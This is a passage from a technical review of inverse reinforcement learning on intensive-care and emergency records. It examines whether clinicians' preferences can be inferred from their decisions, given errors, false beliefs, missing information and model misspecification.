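Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, argue that two standard measures cannot detect a related failure, in which a model copies harmful patterns such as the withdrawal of treatment at the start of comfort care. The measures are prediction error and *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns the new policy's Q-values from recorded steps. Ren and Liao artificially changed patients' measurements in MIMIC-III and compared the models' responses with sepsis guidelines. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, which contradicts the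 guidelines, while another responded consistently.

Researchers could audit a recovered reward in the same way, by changing one measurement and checking whether the reward moves in a medically sensible direction. But this audit compares the reward with guidelines, which clinicians don't always follow. If the recorded doctors reduced vasopressors for dying patients with rising lactate, a reward that accurately modeled their decisions would fail the audit.

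## What does it mean to assume that clinicians act optimally, and what follows if they do not?

Even if only one reward fit the treatment records, that reward would describe clinicians' preferences only if clinicians chose treatments the way the algorithm assumes. Researchers call this assumption optimality or near-optimality, but they use several versions of it, and each allows for different mistakes.

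### Three versions of the assumption

The strictest version of the assumption is that every recorded treatment was the best one available under the clinician's own reward. Ng and Russell's original method relies on it. This version allows clinicians to have unusual preferences but not to make mistakes. Suppose two patients both have the reintubation risks from the earlier example, 20% if extubated today and 10% if extubated tomorrow. If a doctor extubates one today and waits with the other, both decisions can be best only if a reintubation is exactly as bad as ten days on the ventilator. The method would reach that conclusion even if one of the decisions was a mistake, so a single mistake can determine the whole estimate.

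Rawat and Rust point out that an MDP usually has one best action in each state, so an optimal decision-maker would always do the same thing in the same state. Real decisions often vary in the same state, and the policies that researchers estimate from data mostly mix several actions.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but assumes that they are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. With β at 1, a doctor choosing between two treatments picks the worse one 27% of the time if their Q-values differ by 1, and 5% of the time if they differ by 3. Under this assumption the best treatment is always the most likely choice, which rules out a mistake that most clinicians make in the same situation.

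The assumption also rules out mistakes that come in clusters. *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments* (Enayati, Sir and colleagues, 2021) lists crowding, shift work, interruptions and cognitive load among the possible causes of diagnostic error. A crowded night affects many decisions at once and may produce the most errors among the sickest patients, for whom errors do the most harm.

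The predicted error rate also depends on the number of options. If one of the 25 dose combinations in the hypotension study is better than each of the others by 1 and β is 1, the formula predicts that clinicians will choose it only 10% of the time, because each of the other 24 also gets some probability. Dividing doses into finer levels therefore makes the modelled clinicians more error-prone without any change in the real ones.

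A weaker assumption is that the treatment clinicians choose most often for each kind of patient is the best one. Under this assumption, individual doctors can err often, and serious errors can be as frequent as minor ones. But it still fails if most of the doctors in a unit share an outdated belief.

### The case for the assumption

It is more reasonable to assume near-optimal behaviour from clinicians than from most people. They train for years, follow guidelines and see the results of many decisions within days. As Riachi and colleagues note, patients usually trust that a practitioner is trying to improve their health. A doctor who seems to err may also know something that the records don't contain, which is how economists explain departures from the predicted treatment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), who criticise the assumption of rational behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient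 to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, still call it an often acceptable approximation, but they warn that people who miss an achievable goal may not have wanted to miss it.

Guidelines make decisions more consistent, but they can hide an individual doctor's preferences. Many US emergency departments assess chest pain with the HEART score, which combines the patient's history, age, risk factors and test results. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation*, the score identifies 96% of patients who will have a major cardiac event but correctly clears only about half of those who won't. A doctor who follows it will look very reluctant to miss a heart attack, whatever her own view, because the score is designed to miss few cases even if it raises many false alarms.

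Clinicians also learn more reliably from some mistakes than from others. A doctor who extubates a patient too early finds out when the tube has to go back in. If she waits too long, the tube comes out a day later and nobody learns that the patient could have managed without it a day earlier. A doctor who overestimates the risk of extubation may therefore rarely see evidence that she is wrong.

### How a false belief looks like a preference

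Suppose a doctor believes that extubation succeeds in 70% of patients like the one in front of her, when it really succeeds in 90%. She scores a success as 1, waiting as 0 and a failure as −3. By her beliefs, extubating is worth

$$0.7 - 0.3\times 3 = -0.2$$

so she waits. An analyst gets the true figure of 90% from the records and assumes that she knows it too. If a failure is $k$ times as bad as a success is good, waiting is the right decision only if

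$$0.9 - 0.1k \le 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\ge 9$$

The analyst concludes that the clinician considers a failed extubation at least nine times as bad as a successful one is good. She actually considers it three times as bad, and if she had known the correct success rate, she would have valued extubation at 0.6 and removed the tube.

More patients won't necessarily correct the error. Suppose the doctor considers a failure 3 times as bad as a success is good, but believes every risk of failure is three times its true value $f$. Extubation is then worth $(1-3f)-3\times 3f = 1-12f$ to her. A well-informed doctor who considers a failure 11 times as bad as a success is good values it at $(1-f)-11f$, which is also $1-12f$. The two doctors make the same decisions, with the same Boltzmann probabilities, for every patient whose true risk is no more than a third, so an analyst can't tell them apart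 from any number of these patients' treatment records. The analyst would need other evidence of what the doctor believes, such as her estimate of the risk before each decision.

With correct risks and a $k$ of 3, extubation is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is below 25%. A recommender that uses a $k$ of 11 would extubate only below about 8%. A typical patient's risk is 10% to 20%, which falls between the two thresholds. The recommender would keep that patient on the ventilator despite having the correct risks, because the doctor's false belief would have become part of its reward. Perera and colleagues similarly worry that when reinforcement learning in healthcare appears to improve on past practice, it may be imitating flawed decisions in a complex way.

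The same ambiguity affects decisions to treat. One clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described often treating patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". An antibiotic prescription doesn't show whether the clinician thought pneumonia was likely, or unlikely but too dangerous to miss.

### Short planning and other aims

A doctor may also look less far ahead than the analyst assumes. Suppose the patient's reintubation risk is 20% if extubated today and 10% if extubated tomorrow, and that a day on the ventilator counts as 1 unit of harm and a reintubation as 15. Waiting adds 1 unit but prevents an expected 1.5, so it is the better choice. But if the doctor considers only reintubations within a day of extubation, and half of them happen later, she counts only 0.75 units prevented and removes the tube today. The analyst will infer that she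 counts a reintubation as less than 10 units.

The reverse can happen when the analyst's model, rather than the doctor, is short-sighted, as seems to have been the case in Yu and colleagues' ventilation study. If the doctors were thinking further ahead than the model assumed, the algorithm could account for their caution only by changing the weights on more immediate factors.

Doctors can also plan well but pursue something other than the patient's good. Suppose a doctor assigns a failed extubation a penalty of 3 for the harm to the patient and adds another 2 because she fears a lawsuit. An accurate IRL analysis will return a penalty of 5. This correctly describes her motives, but a system that maximises the inferred reward will recommend defensive medicine. Pressure to save money could distort the reward in the other direction, by making an extra day in intensive care look worse for the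 patient than it is.

A shortage of beds works differently, because it can remove an option altogether. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when an algorithm is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Similarly, if the unit is full and a patient has to leave, the doctor can't choose another day of ventilation. An analyst who assumes she could have will conclude that she dislikes ventilator days.

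In Freedman and colleagues' most extreme case, the algorithm wrongly treats the person's choice as the worst one possible under the true reward and moves strongly towards the opposite reward. They also found that some errors about the available options do less damage than others, so an analyst who is unsure what the options were could deliberately err on the safer side.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate aims from errors

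Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into decisions and includes all the person's biases and limits. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and wants to infer $R$.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any reward, some planner (a rule that turns a reward into behaviour) produces the observed behaviour. The planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. If a doctor waits too long before extubating, many combinations of reward and planner could therefore explain the delay.

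| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Few failed extubations and few ventilator days | Plans well but overestimates the risk of failure |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does for each patient | Takes the most rewarding action at each moment |
| Many failed extubations and many ventilator days | Plans as in the top row, but against her own aims |

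Records from several hospitals can reduce the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but they don't necessarily help here, because a clinician's habit can specify what she does in every hospital. The practical risk is also large, because if the analyst assumes nothing about how people plan, then for any policy a recommender follows, there is some reward under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

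Choosing the simplest explanation favours empty ones, such as the fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The fixed habit needs that description and a few more lines of code, so it is close to the minimum. A realistic explanation also has to specify which decisions were mistakes and how large they were. The explanation in the bottom row of the table needs only two minus signs more than the one in the top row, so choosing by simplicity also can't separate a doctor who wants her patients to recover from one who wants the opposite.

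The results about empty and reversed explanations hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that a realistic explanation must be much longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people disagree about which choices are rational.

They conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning, which can't be learned from observation alone. Some of these are uncontroversial in medicine, since nobody believes that intensive care doctors want extubations to fail. Assuming that they don't rules out the bottom row, but it doesn't rule out the doctor who triples the risks, because a responsible doctor could hold a $k$ of either 3 or 11.

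### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

In practice, researchers choose a simple model of how people decide and hope that its errors do little harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when this hope is justified, given unlimited data. They asked whether an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule for how people turn rewards into behaviour would still infer a reward with the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, one that ranks all policies in the same order.

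| Model the algorithm assumes | What can be wrong if only the best policies matter | What can be wrong if the full ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of errors, as long as the best actions are the most common and every action sometimes occurs | Only β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some patterns of errors, with no simple description | Only the weight on randomness |

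With the Boltzmann model, a wrong β only rescales the reward, so it does not change the ranking. It can still make the results of a Bayesian analysis look far more certain than they are.

The middle row seems to suggest that clinicians need only be right on average. Their mistakes can depart widely from the Boltzmann formula, and the best policies under the inferred reward will still be correct. But if the best treatment is always the most common one, a researcher can find the best policy by counting treatments, without inferring a reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover how clinicians weigh reintubation against days on the ventilator.

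None of the three models is robust to a wrong transition model or a wrong discount factor. A doctor who overestimates every risk threefold acts on different transition probabilities from the analyst's, and one who thinks only a day ahead acts roughly as if she had a lower discount factor. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that small errors of this kind would have small effects, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they showed that the inferred reward can be far from the true one however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

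Potential-based shaping explains the result for discount factors, because shaping terms cancel only if the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the doctor's discount factor is 0.99, the analyst assumes 0.98, and the inferred reward includes a potential of 1,000 for normal blood pressure. The potential has no effect on the best treatment under the analyst's discount factor, but under the doctor's it leaves an extra penalty of $0.01\times 1{,}000=10$ for every step that ends with normal pressure, which is as large as the value of survival in the earlier example.

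This is a worst case, and few analysts would accept a reward with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these failures, provided that the true reward is among those allowed. Limiting the reward to a short formula, or using a prior that favours small rewards, may therefore offer some protection. Neither would have helped with the doctor who triples the risks, because an apparent $k$ of 11 is an ordinary value.

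The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. Boltzmann rationality implies that clinicians slightly favour extubation if they extubate 51% of a group of patients, and slightly disfavour it if they extubate 49%. Finding the direction of a weak preference therefore requires an almost perfect estimate of behaviour.

### A more hopeful result

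Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also prove, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that a tiny error in the assumed model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. They argue that this is unlikely in practice, because their proof places the deviations at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and there is no reason to expect real biases to follow that pattern.

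They then assumed that choices respond smoothly to the reward, which roughly means that once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. They also assumed that only one reward fits the data. Under these conditions, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour. A better model of the decision-maker therefore lowers the limit on the error.

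For false beliefs about the effects of actions, their upper limit on the mismatch is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and Δ measures the difference between believed and true probabilities. For the doctor who believes 70% instead of 90%, Δ is 0.4, because she is wrong by 0.2 about success and by 0.2 about failure. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 16,000. For comparison, if a doctor waits half the time and the model predicts that she waits 99% of the time, the mismatch is only about 1.6. The formula guarantees that the error vanishes as beliefs become accurate, but for long stays it says nothing useful about a belief as wrong as this one.

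The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues tested simulated agents that were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and they recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed. In every test, the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour. However, the improved models of the human players combined near-optimal play with a policy cloned from their own play. Hospital researchers cannot improve their models this way, because they would need to know in advance how clinicians behave under each possible reward. The game also had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, so there was no trade-off to recover.

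A known bias can even help the analyst infer preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so their choices reveal nothing about those rewards, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward and so shows which one it is. Similarly, the choices of a doctor known to be optimistic about difficult extubations would reveal how much she wants the tube out in cases where a realistic colleague would wait.

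### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner along with the reward. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

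They tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around grids of 196 squares. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident about the effects of their moves, and half also made random errors. The score is the share of the maximum reward earned by a new plan based on the inferred reward.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
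| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, not assumed close to optimal | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The strict assumption of optimality performed worst on demonstrators who made random errors. When a demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, the strict assumption scored 8.5%, compared with 90.7% for the Boltzmann assumption.

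Learning the planner lowered scores because the neural network that represented it planned imperfectly. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the method that used known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the inferred preferences are accurate. On these grids, a plan that reaches the best square and stays there can score nearly as well as possible, even if the inferred reward is wrong about how the other squares compare.

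### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied a simpler problem called *inverse decision theory*, in which each case requires a single choice between two options. Their running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor who follows this rule and treats from 5% upwards considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

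To find $c$, the analyst looks for the probability at which her decisions switch. Obvious cases don't help, because every doctor treats a certain heart attack and nobody treats a patient who certainly isn't having one. Laidlaw and Russell proved that the number of decisions needed to estimate $c$ to within ε, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, is

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

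where $p_c\,\varepsilon$ is the share of patients whose probability lies within ε of the threshold, on each side. If 1% of patients are within 0.01 on each side, 369 decisions are enough for 95% confidence. If only one patient in a thousand is that close, the analyst needs about 3,700. If there are no uncertain cases at all, no amount of data will do.

Their method also tolerates some systematic errors. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Her decisions may then be well short of optimal, but the analyst can still recover $c$ exactly if she makes the best possible use of those two measurements. The analyst can do this even without knowing which information she ignored, although that requires more recorded decisions and further technical conditions.

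This result doesn't help with a doctor who misjudges every risk. Suppose she thinks a heart attack is twice as likely as it is, and treats patients whose risk she puts at 10% or more. The analyst sees her start treating at a true risk of 5% and concludes that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it nine times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell also propose estimating $c$ separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to test whether doctors treat them fairly. A difference could mean that doctors care less about missing a heart attack in one group, or that they misjudge that group's risk.

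### Evidence from real clinicians

Researchers can separate skill from preference more easily when they later learn the right answer for each patient, as they often do in diagnosis. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* compared three radiologists who read scans for lung tuberculosis. The published percentages correspond to 55 patients with the disease and 325 without it.

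| Radiologist's experience | Missed cases | False alarms | Patients suspected of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 15 | 57 | 97 |
| 15 years | 17 | 85 | 123 |
| 22 years | 9 | 121 | 167 |

The radiologist with 22 years' experience missed six fewer cases than the one with eight years' experience but raised 64 more false alarms. This difference could reflect a preference, since the trade-off is worthwhile for anyone who considers a missed case at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The radiologist with 15 years' experience did worse than the least experienced one on both counts, which is not an improvement under any weighting of the two errors. The two extra missed cases may be due to chance, but the 28 extra false alarms are harder to attribute to it.

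The radiologist with 15 years' experience suspected tuberculosis more often than the least experienced one, but also missed slightly more cases. An analyst who had only the last column, and assumed that all three radiologists were equally skilled, would wrongly infer that the one with 15 years' experience was more afraid of missing the disease.

The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu examined the same distinction in radiologists' diagnoses of pneumonia. They concluded that skill accounted for a substantial part of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed it. They also found that less skilled radiologists tended to diagnose it more readily, because radiologists regard missing a case as worse than diagnosing one wrongly. A low threshold for diagnosis can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty, and two radiologists with the same preferences may use different thresholds because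 their skill differs.

Testing for heart attacks provides a different kind of evidence. Chest pain accounts for about 7.8 million emergency visits a year in the United States, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings* reports that further heart tests on low-risk patients use up beds and money without improving diagnosis. Overtesting alone could reflect a preference, such as a strong fear of missing a heart attack or of being sued. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency doctors also did not test many patients whose predicted risk was high.

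Preferences alone do not easily explain both findings. Suppose a doctor tests a patient with a 1% risk of a heart attack but doesn't test one with a 10% risk. Testing the first patient makes sense only if a missed heart attack is at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, while not testing the second makes sense only if it is at most nine times as bad. No weighting makes both decisions optimal. A Boltzmann model treats the conflict as noise and returns a compromise weighting that may fit neither decision. The doctor may have had a good reason that isn't in the records, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer could partly check for this by following what happened to the untested patients. Ventilation records don't allow the same check, because they don't show whether extubation would have succeeded on a day when the patient was kept on the ventilator.

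## Can a clinician's mistake be told apart from information missing in the record?

Benac and colleagues describe a case in which a missing measurement looks like medical error. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. They choose correctly every time, but the database doesn't include blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary IRL sees seemingly identical patients receiving different treatments, and concludes that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are wrong.

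With β at 1, the 75:25 split implies that B's Q-value exceeds A's by log 3, or about 1.1, for every patient. A recommender built on this reward would recommend B for everyone, including the quarter who need A. An analyst who discarded the unusual decisions as errors would remove exactly the patients with low blood pressure.

The same records could also come from a hospital where blood pressure doesn't matter, B is always better, and a quarter of the patients see a doctor who wrongly prefers A. An analyst who has only the recorded states and treatments can't tell which hospital they came from. Benac and colleagues say the choice between these explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the data collection or the doctors more, and they choose to trust the doctors.

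Information missing from the record can explain a doctor's choice only if the doctor had it. Suppose a laboratory result that favours treatment A arrives an hour after the decision. Giving treatment B was then reasonable, even if it turned out badly, and the result can't explain why another doctor chose A. If the database lists the result under the time when staff drew the blood, the analyst may assume that the doctor knew it.

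### The smallest change that makes the decisions look optimal

Benac and colleagues' method, *minimum-perturbation IRL*, estimates how much the reward would have to vary between patients for the recorded decisions to look optimal. It has two phases:

1. Fit one reward for all patients from the recorded measurements, using maximum causal entropy IRL.
2. Freeze that reward, then look for small adjustments for each patient that make the recorded treatments more likely.

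For patient $n$ in recorded state $x$, the adjusted reward for treatment $a$ is

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the shared reward. The points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are typical patient states, and $\kappa$ is 1 when the patient's state is at such a point and falls towards 0 with distance. $z_{n,k,a}$ is how much the reward for treatment $a$ changes for this patient near point $k$. The size of a patient's adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers.

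In the blood pressure example, adding 2.2 to A's reward for one patient turns A's disadvantage of 1.1 into an advantage of 1.1. The modelled probability of A then rises from 25% to 75%.

Freezing the shared reward leaves the adjustments to explain only what the recorded measurements can't. The algorithm also penalises large adjustments, because without a penalty they could encode each patient's entire sequence of treatments and match every decision. Their size is measured in units of reward, so it depends on how random the model assumes choices to be. Benac and colleagues keep the assumed randomness fixed to make their results comparable.

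### Tests on simulated and real decisions

In the simplest test, a simulated expert moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a signal hidden from the algorithm. Ordinary IRL matched nearly all the moves outside the square but only 67.9% of those inside it. The adjustments raised the match inside the square to 99.6%, and their average size was 1.2. The average size was 1.1 when one signal controlled two successive turns and 2.7 when each turn had its own signal. The size therefore reflected how much information was hidden, not just how many decisions it affected.

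The next two tests hid measurements on purpose. One used a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions for a brain tumour. The other used 1,684 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, all of patients with hypotension. The choice at each hourly step was no treatment, a vasopressor, fluids, or both.

| What the algorithm sees | Match, ordinary IRL | Match with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
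| *Cancer:* all but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| *Cancer:* time and two measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| *Cancer:* time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| *Hypotension:* all 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| *Hypotension:* time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| *Hypotension:* time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as Benac and colleagues hid more of the useful measurements, but hiding the weak predictors made almost no difference. The method can therefore indicate which recorded measurements matter to clinicians' decisions. It can also show when in treatment the recorded measurements explain decisions worst, which would help researchers decide which charts to read.

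The adjustments that remain when all the measurements are included, with a size of 5.63, are harder to interpret. If the clinicians acted almost optimally, some information must be missing, such as what they saw at the bedside. But the method assumes that they acted almost optimally, so it can't show that anything was missing. Habits, differences between doctors and the kinds of systematic error in the previous section would also require adjustments. In the hospital where one doctor wrongly prefers A, the method would make the same adjustments for her patients as for the patients with low blood pressure. Benac and colleagues don't report a test with simulated doctors who have the same information as the algorithm and still make systematic mistakes.

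### How much the extra parameters explain

Some of the improvement in matching comes from giving each patient separate parameters. The hypotension model has 30 points and four treatments, so each stay has 120 adjustable numbers. Across 1,684 stays, about 202,000 numbers are fitted to roughly 100,000 decisions. The penalty pushes many of these numbers towards zero, but the model is still very flexible.

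When the state contained only the time, the match rate was 90.2%, slightly higher than the 89.4% with all the measurements. The 30 points are then moments in the stay, and the adjustments can encode which treatment the patient was receiving around each one. Because treatments often continue for hours, this could reproduce much of the treatment chart without any medical information. A match rate of about 90% is therefore not evidence that the method has found the clinicians' reasons.

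Benac and colleagues compare this rate with 50% to 60% for the strongest earlier methods on the same task. But their method has a large advantage because it fits each patient's adjustments to the same treatments it is then tested on. They report one run per setting, with no error bars and no results on withheld decisions.

Researchers could measure the effect of the extra parameters by fitting the adjustments to the first half of each stay and predicting the second half. The predictions should improve if the missing information is lasting, such as the patient's frailty, but a doctor's lasting habit would also improve them if the same doctor stayed in charge. Researchers could also swap several-hour blocks of treatment between patients with similar recorded measurements and run the method again. The swaps would break most of the link between treatments and anything unrecorded about the patient,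 so any remaining improvement in matching would come mainly from the model's flexibility.

### When hidden information does no harm

Other researchers have studied when an algorithm can do as well as an expert who saw more than the record contains. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones that film traffic from above. Drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead, which the drones can't see. In a numerical version, the driver always scores 1, while a policy that perfectly copies the driver's recorded behaviour scores 0.5.

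Copying the doctors in the blood pressure example fails in the same way. The copy gives A to a random 25% of patients, so it picks the right treatment only $0.25^2+0.75^2=62.5\%$ of the time. The doctors are always right, and giving B to everyone would be right 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved when imitation is guaranteed to work, given a *causal diagram*, a drawing of which variables influence which others. Some set of recorded variables must account for every link between treatment and outcome other than the treatment's own effect. This condition fails when unrecorded blood pressure influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. But if doctors choose between two equally good fluids according to what is in stock, a policy that copies them does as well as they do, because the stock doesn't affect the outcome. The stock can still distort the inferred preferences, as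 a bed shortage can.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to IRL. In one example, a driver hears a car horn that the drones can't record, and always responds correctly. Every recorded combination of traffic and acceleration then has a perfect outcome, so acceleration seems to make no difference, and the policy from ordinary IRL scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1. Similarly, if every patient recovers because the doctor chose the right treatment, the outcomes make the choice of treatment look unimportant.

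They use the causal diagram to select the recorded variables for each decision, sometimes leaving some out, and then run a standard IRL algorithm. In a test with real highway measurements and an artificial reward, the resulting policy did at least as well as the expert, while ordinary IRL and behavioural cloning did worse than the expert. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) has since introduced versions that work much better on long tasks.

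These guarantees, like Abbeel and Ng's, cover the policy's performance, not the inferred reward. They also depend on the diagram. An analyst who doesn't think of the patient's cough will leave it out of the diagram and may wrongly conclude that the recorded variables are enough.

Without such knowledge, imitation is not guaranteed to match the expert's performance. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues considered hidden information that affects the treatment, the reward and the patient's next state. They proved that the records are always consistent with some possible world in which every learned policy does worse than the expert. Guarantees are possible if the hidden information affects only the reward or only the next state.

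The proof uses limits on what can be learned from the records. Suppose clinicians extubate 10% of a group of similar-looking patients, and 90% of those extubations succeed. If clinicians extubated the whole group, the success rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the others failed, to 99%, if they all succeeded. If clinicians had extubated 90% with the same success rate, the range would be only 81% to 91%. The records are least informative about the treatments that clinicians avoid.

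A patient's earlier treatment can partly make up for missing information. A doctor who has kept a vasopressor dose unusually low all night may know something that will also affect the next decision. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the history in this way. They also use it to filter out disturbances that neither the expert nor the algorithm could see, provided that these simply add to the intended action and fade after a known number of steps. But they note that what the expert knew remains unidentifiable, so in this example the low dose could equally well be a habit.

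### Data that could settle a case

Outcomes can show that doctors knew something the data lack. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the nine items in a standard risk score. In 44 pairs, doctors admitted only one patient, and only one had a bad outcome, such as urgent treatment for the bleeding or death within 30 days. The admitted patient had the bad outcome in 42 of these 44 pairs, compared with an expected 22 if the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine items.

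The same doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an outcome that justified admission. Admitting only patients with a risk score above 1 would have reduced admissions to 80% and still caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. Doctors can therefore have useful information that is missing from the record and still make questionable decisions. The test is harder to apply to intensive care treatment because it assumes that decisions don't change the outcome. If a doctor spots a patient in danger and prevents the harm, the treatment would seem unnecessary.

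Showing that a decision was a mistake requires stronger assumptions. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proved that hidden information or unusual preferences can explain any pattern of decisions unless the analyst makes two assumptions. The first is that some recorded characteristics affect the risk but not how much the decision-maker minds each kind of error. The second limits what could have happened to people if they had been treated differently.

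Rambachan applied this approach to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by other judges help to set limits on how often the defendants a judge detained would have missed court. Under these assumptions, a judge must be making a mistake if a group she releases misses court more often than a group she detains possibly could. At least 20% of the judges made such mistakes.

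Hospitals could use the same idea if patients see whichever doctor is on duty. Some patients a cautious doctor keeps on the ventilator will resemble patients a bolder colleague extubated. Researchers would need to know who made each decision, but MIMIC's ventilation entries don't include that.

Clinical notes could supply clinicians' reasons directly. *Multimodal data for predictive medicine* (2026) gives the example of a note recording that staff increased a vasopressor because blood pressure stayed low. Notes can also show that an apparent mistake was not one. HealthExec's *AIM: Coronary quality measures in EHRs infrequent, yet ignored* describes a study of 47,075 heart patients by Karen Kmetik and colleagues. They read 592 records in which software had flagged a failure to prescribe a recommended drug, and found that in about three-quarters of them the software had missed either a prescription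 or a reason for an exception.

Hospitals can also ask doctors to enter a reason when they depart from a recommendation. Stephen Persell and colleagues had other doctors review 650 of these entries, and the reviewers judged about 94% appropriate, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM: Medical exceptions appropriate 94% of the time*. This supports assuming that doctors who depart from a recommendation have a good reason, although doctors may find it easier to record a reason when they have a good one. The reviewers could also share the doctors' mistaken beliefs.

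A clinician's forecast of what a treatment will do is easier to check than the clinician's reason for choosing it. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that sequential decisions alone can't identify the better-informed decision-maker when nobody sees what the alternatives would have led to. It concludes that the most valuable addition is a forecast of the consequences of the action taken.

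A doctor could write down her estimate of the risk of reintubation before each extubation. Suppose she estimates a 40% risk for a group of patients, while a model based on the chart estimates 20%. If 40% of them need reintubation, she has probably noticed something that the chart lacks, and if 20% do, she is overestimating the risk. To check her estimates for patients she keeps on the ventilator, researchers would still need to find similar patients whom a colleague extubated.

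## Can preferences be learned from clinicians who err, disagree or change?

Hospitals rarely record the forecasts that would separate a doctor's beliefs from her aims, so researchers have also tried to make IRL depend less on near-optimal decisions. They then need another assumption, because behaviour alone can't separate aims from errors. For example, they might assume that the majority is usually right, or that a medical rule can identify bad decisions.

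Researchers have tried all but two of the resulting methods on patient data. One, which separates shared constraints from individual preferences, has run only on a small grid. The other, a proposal for learning from doctors' rejections of AI advice, has no published results yet.

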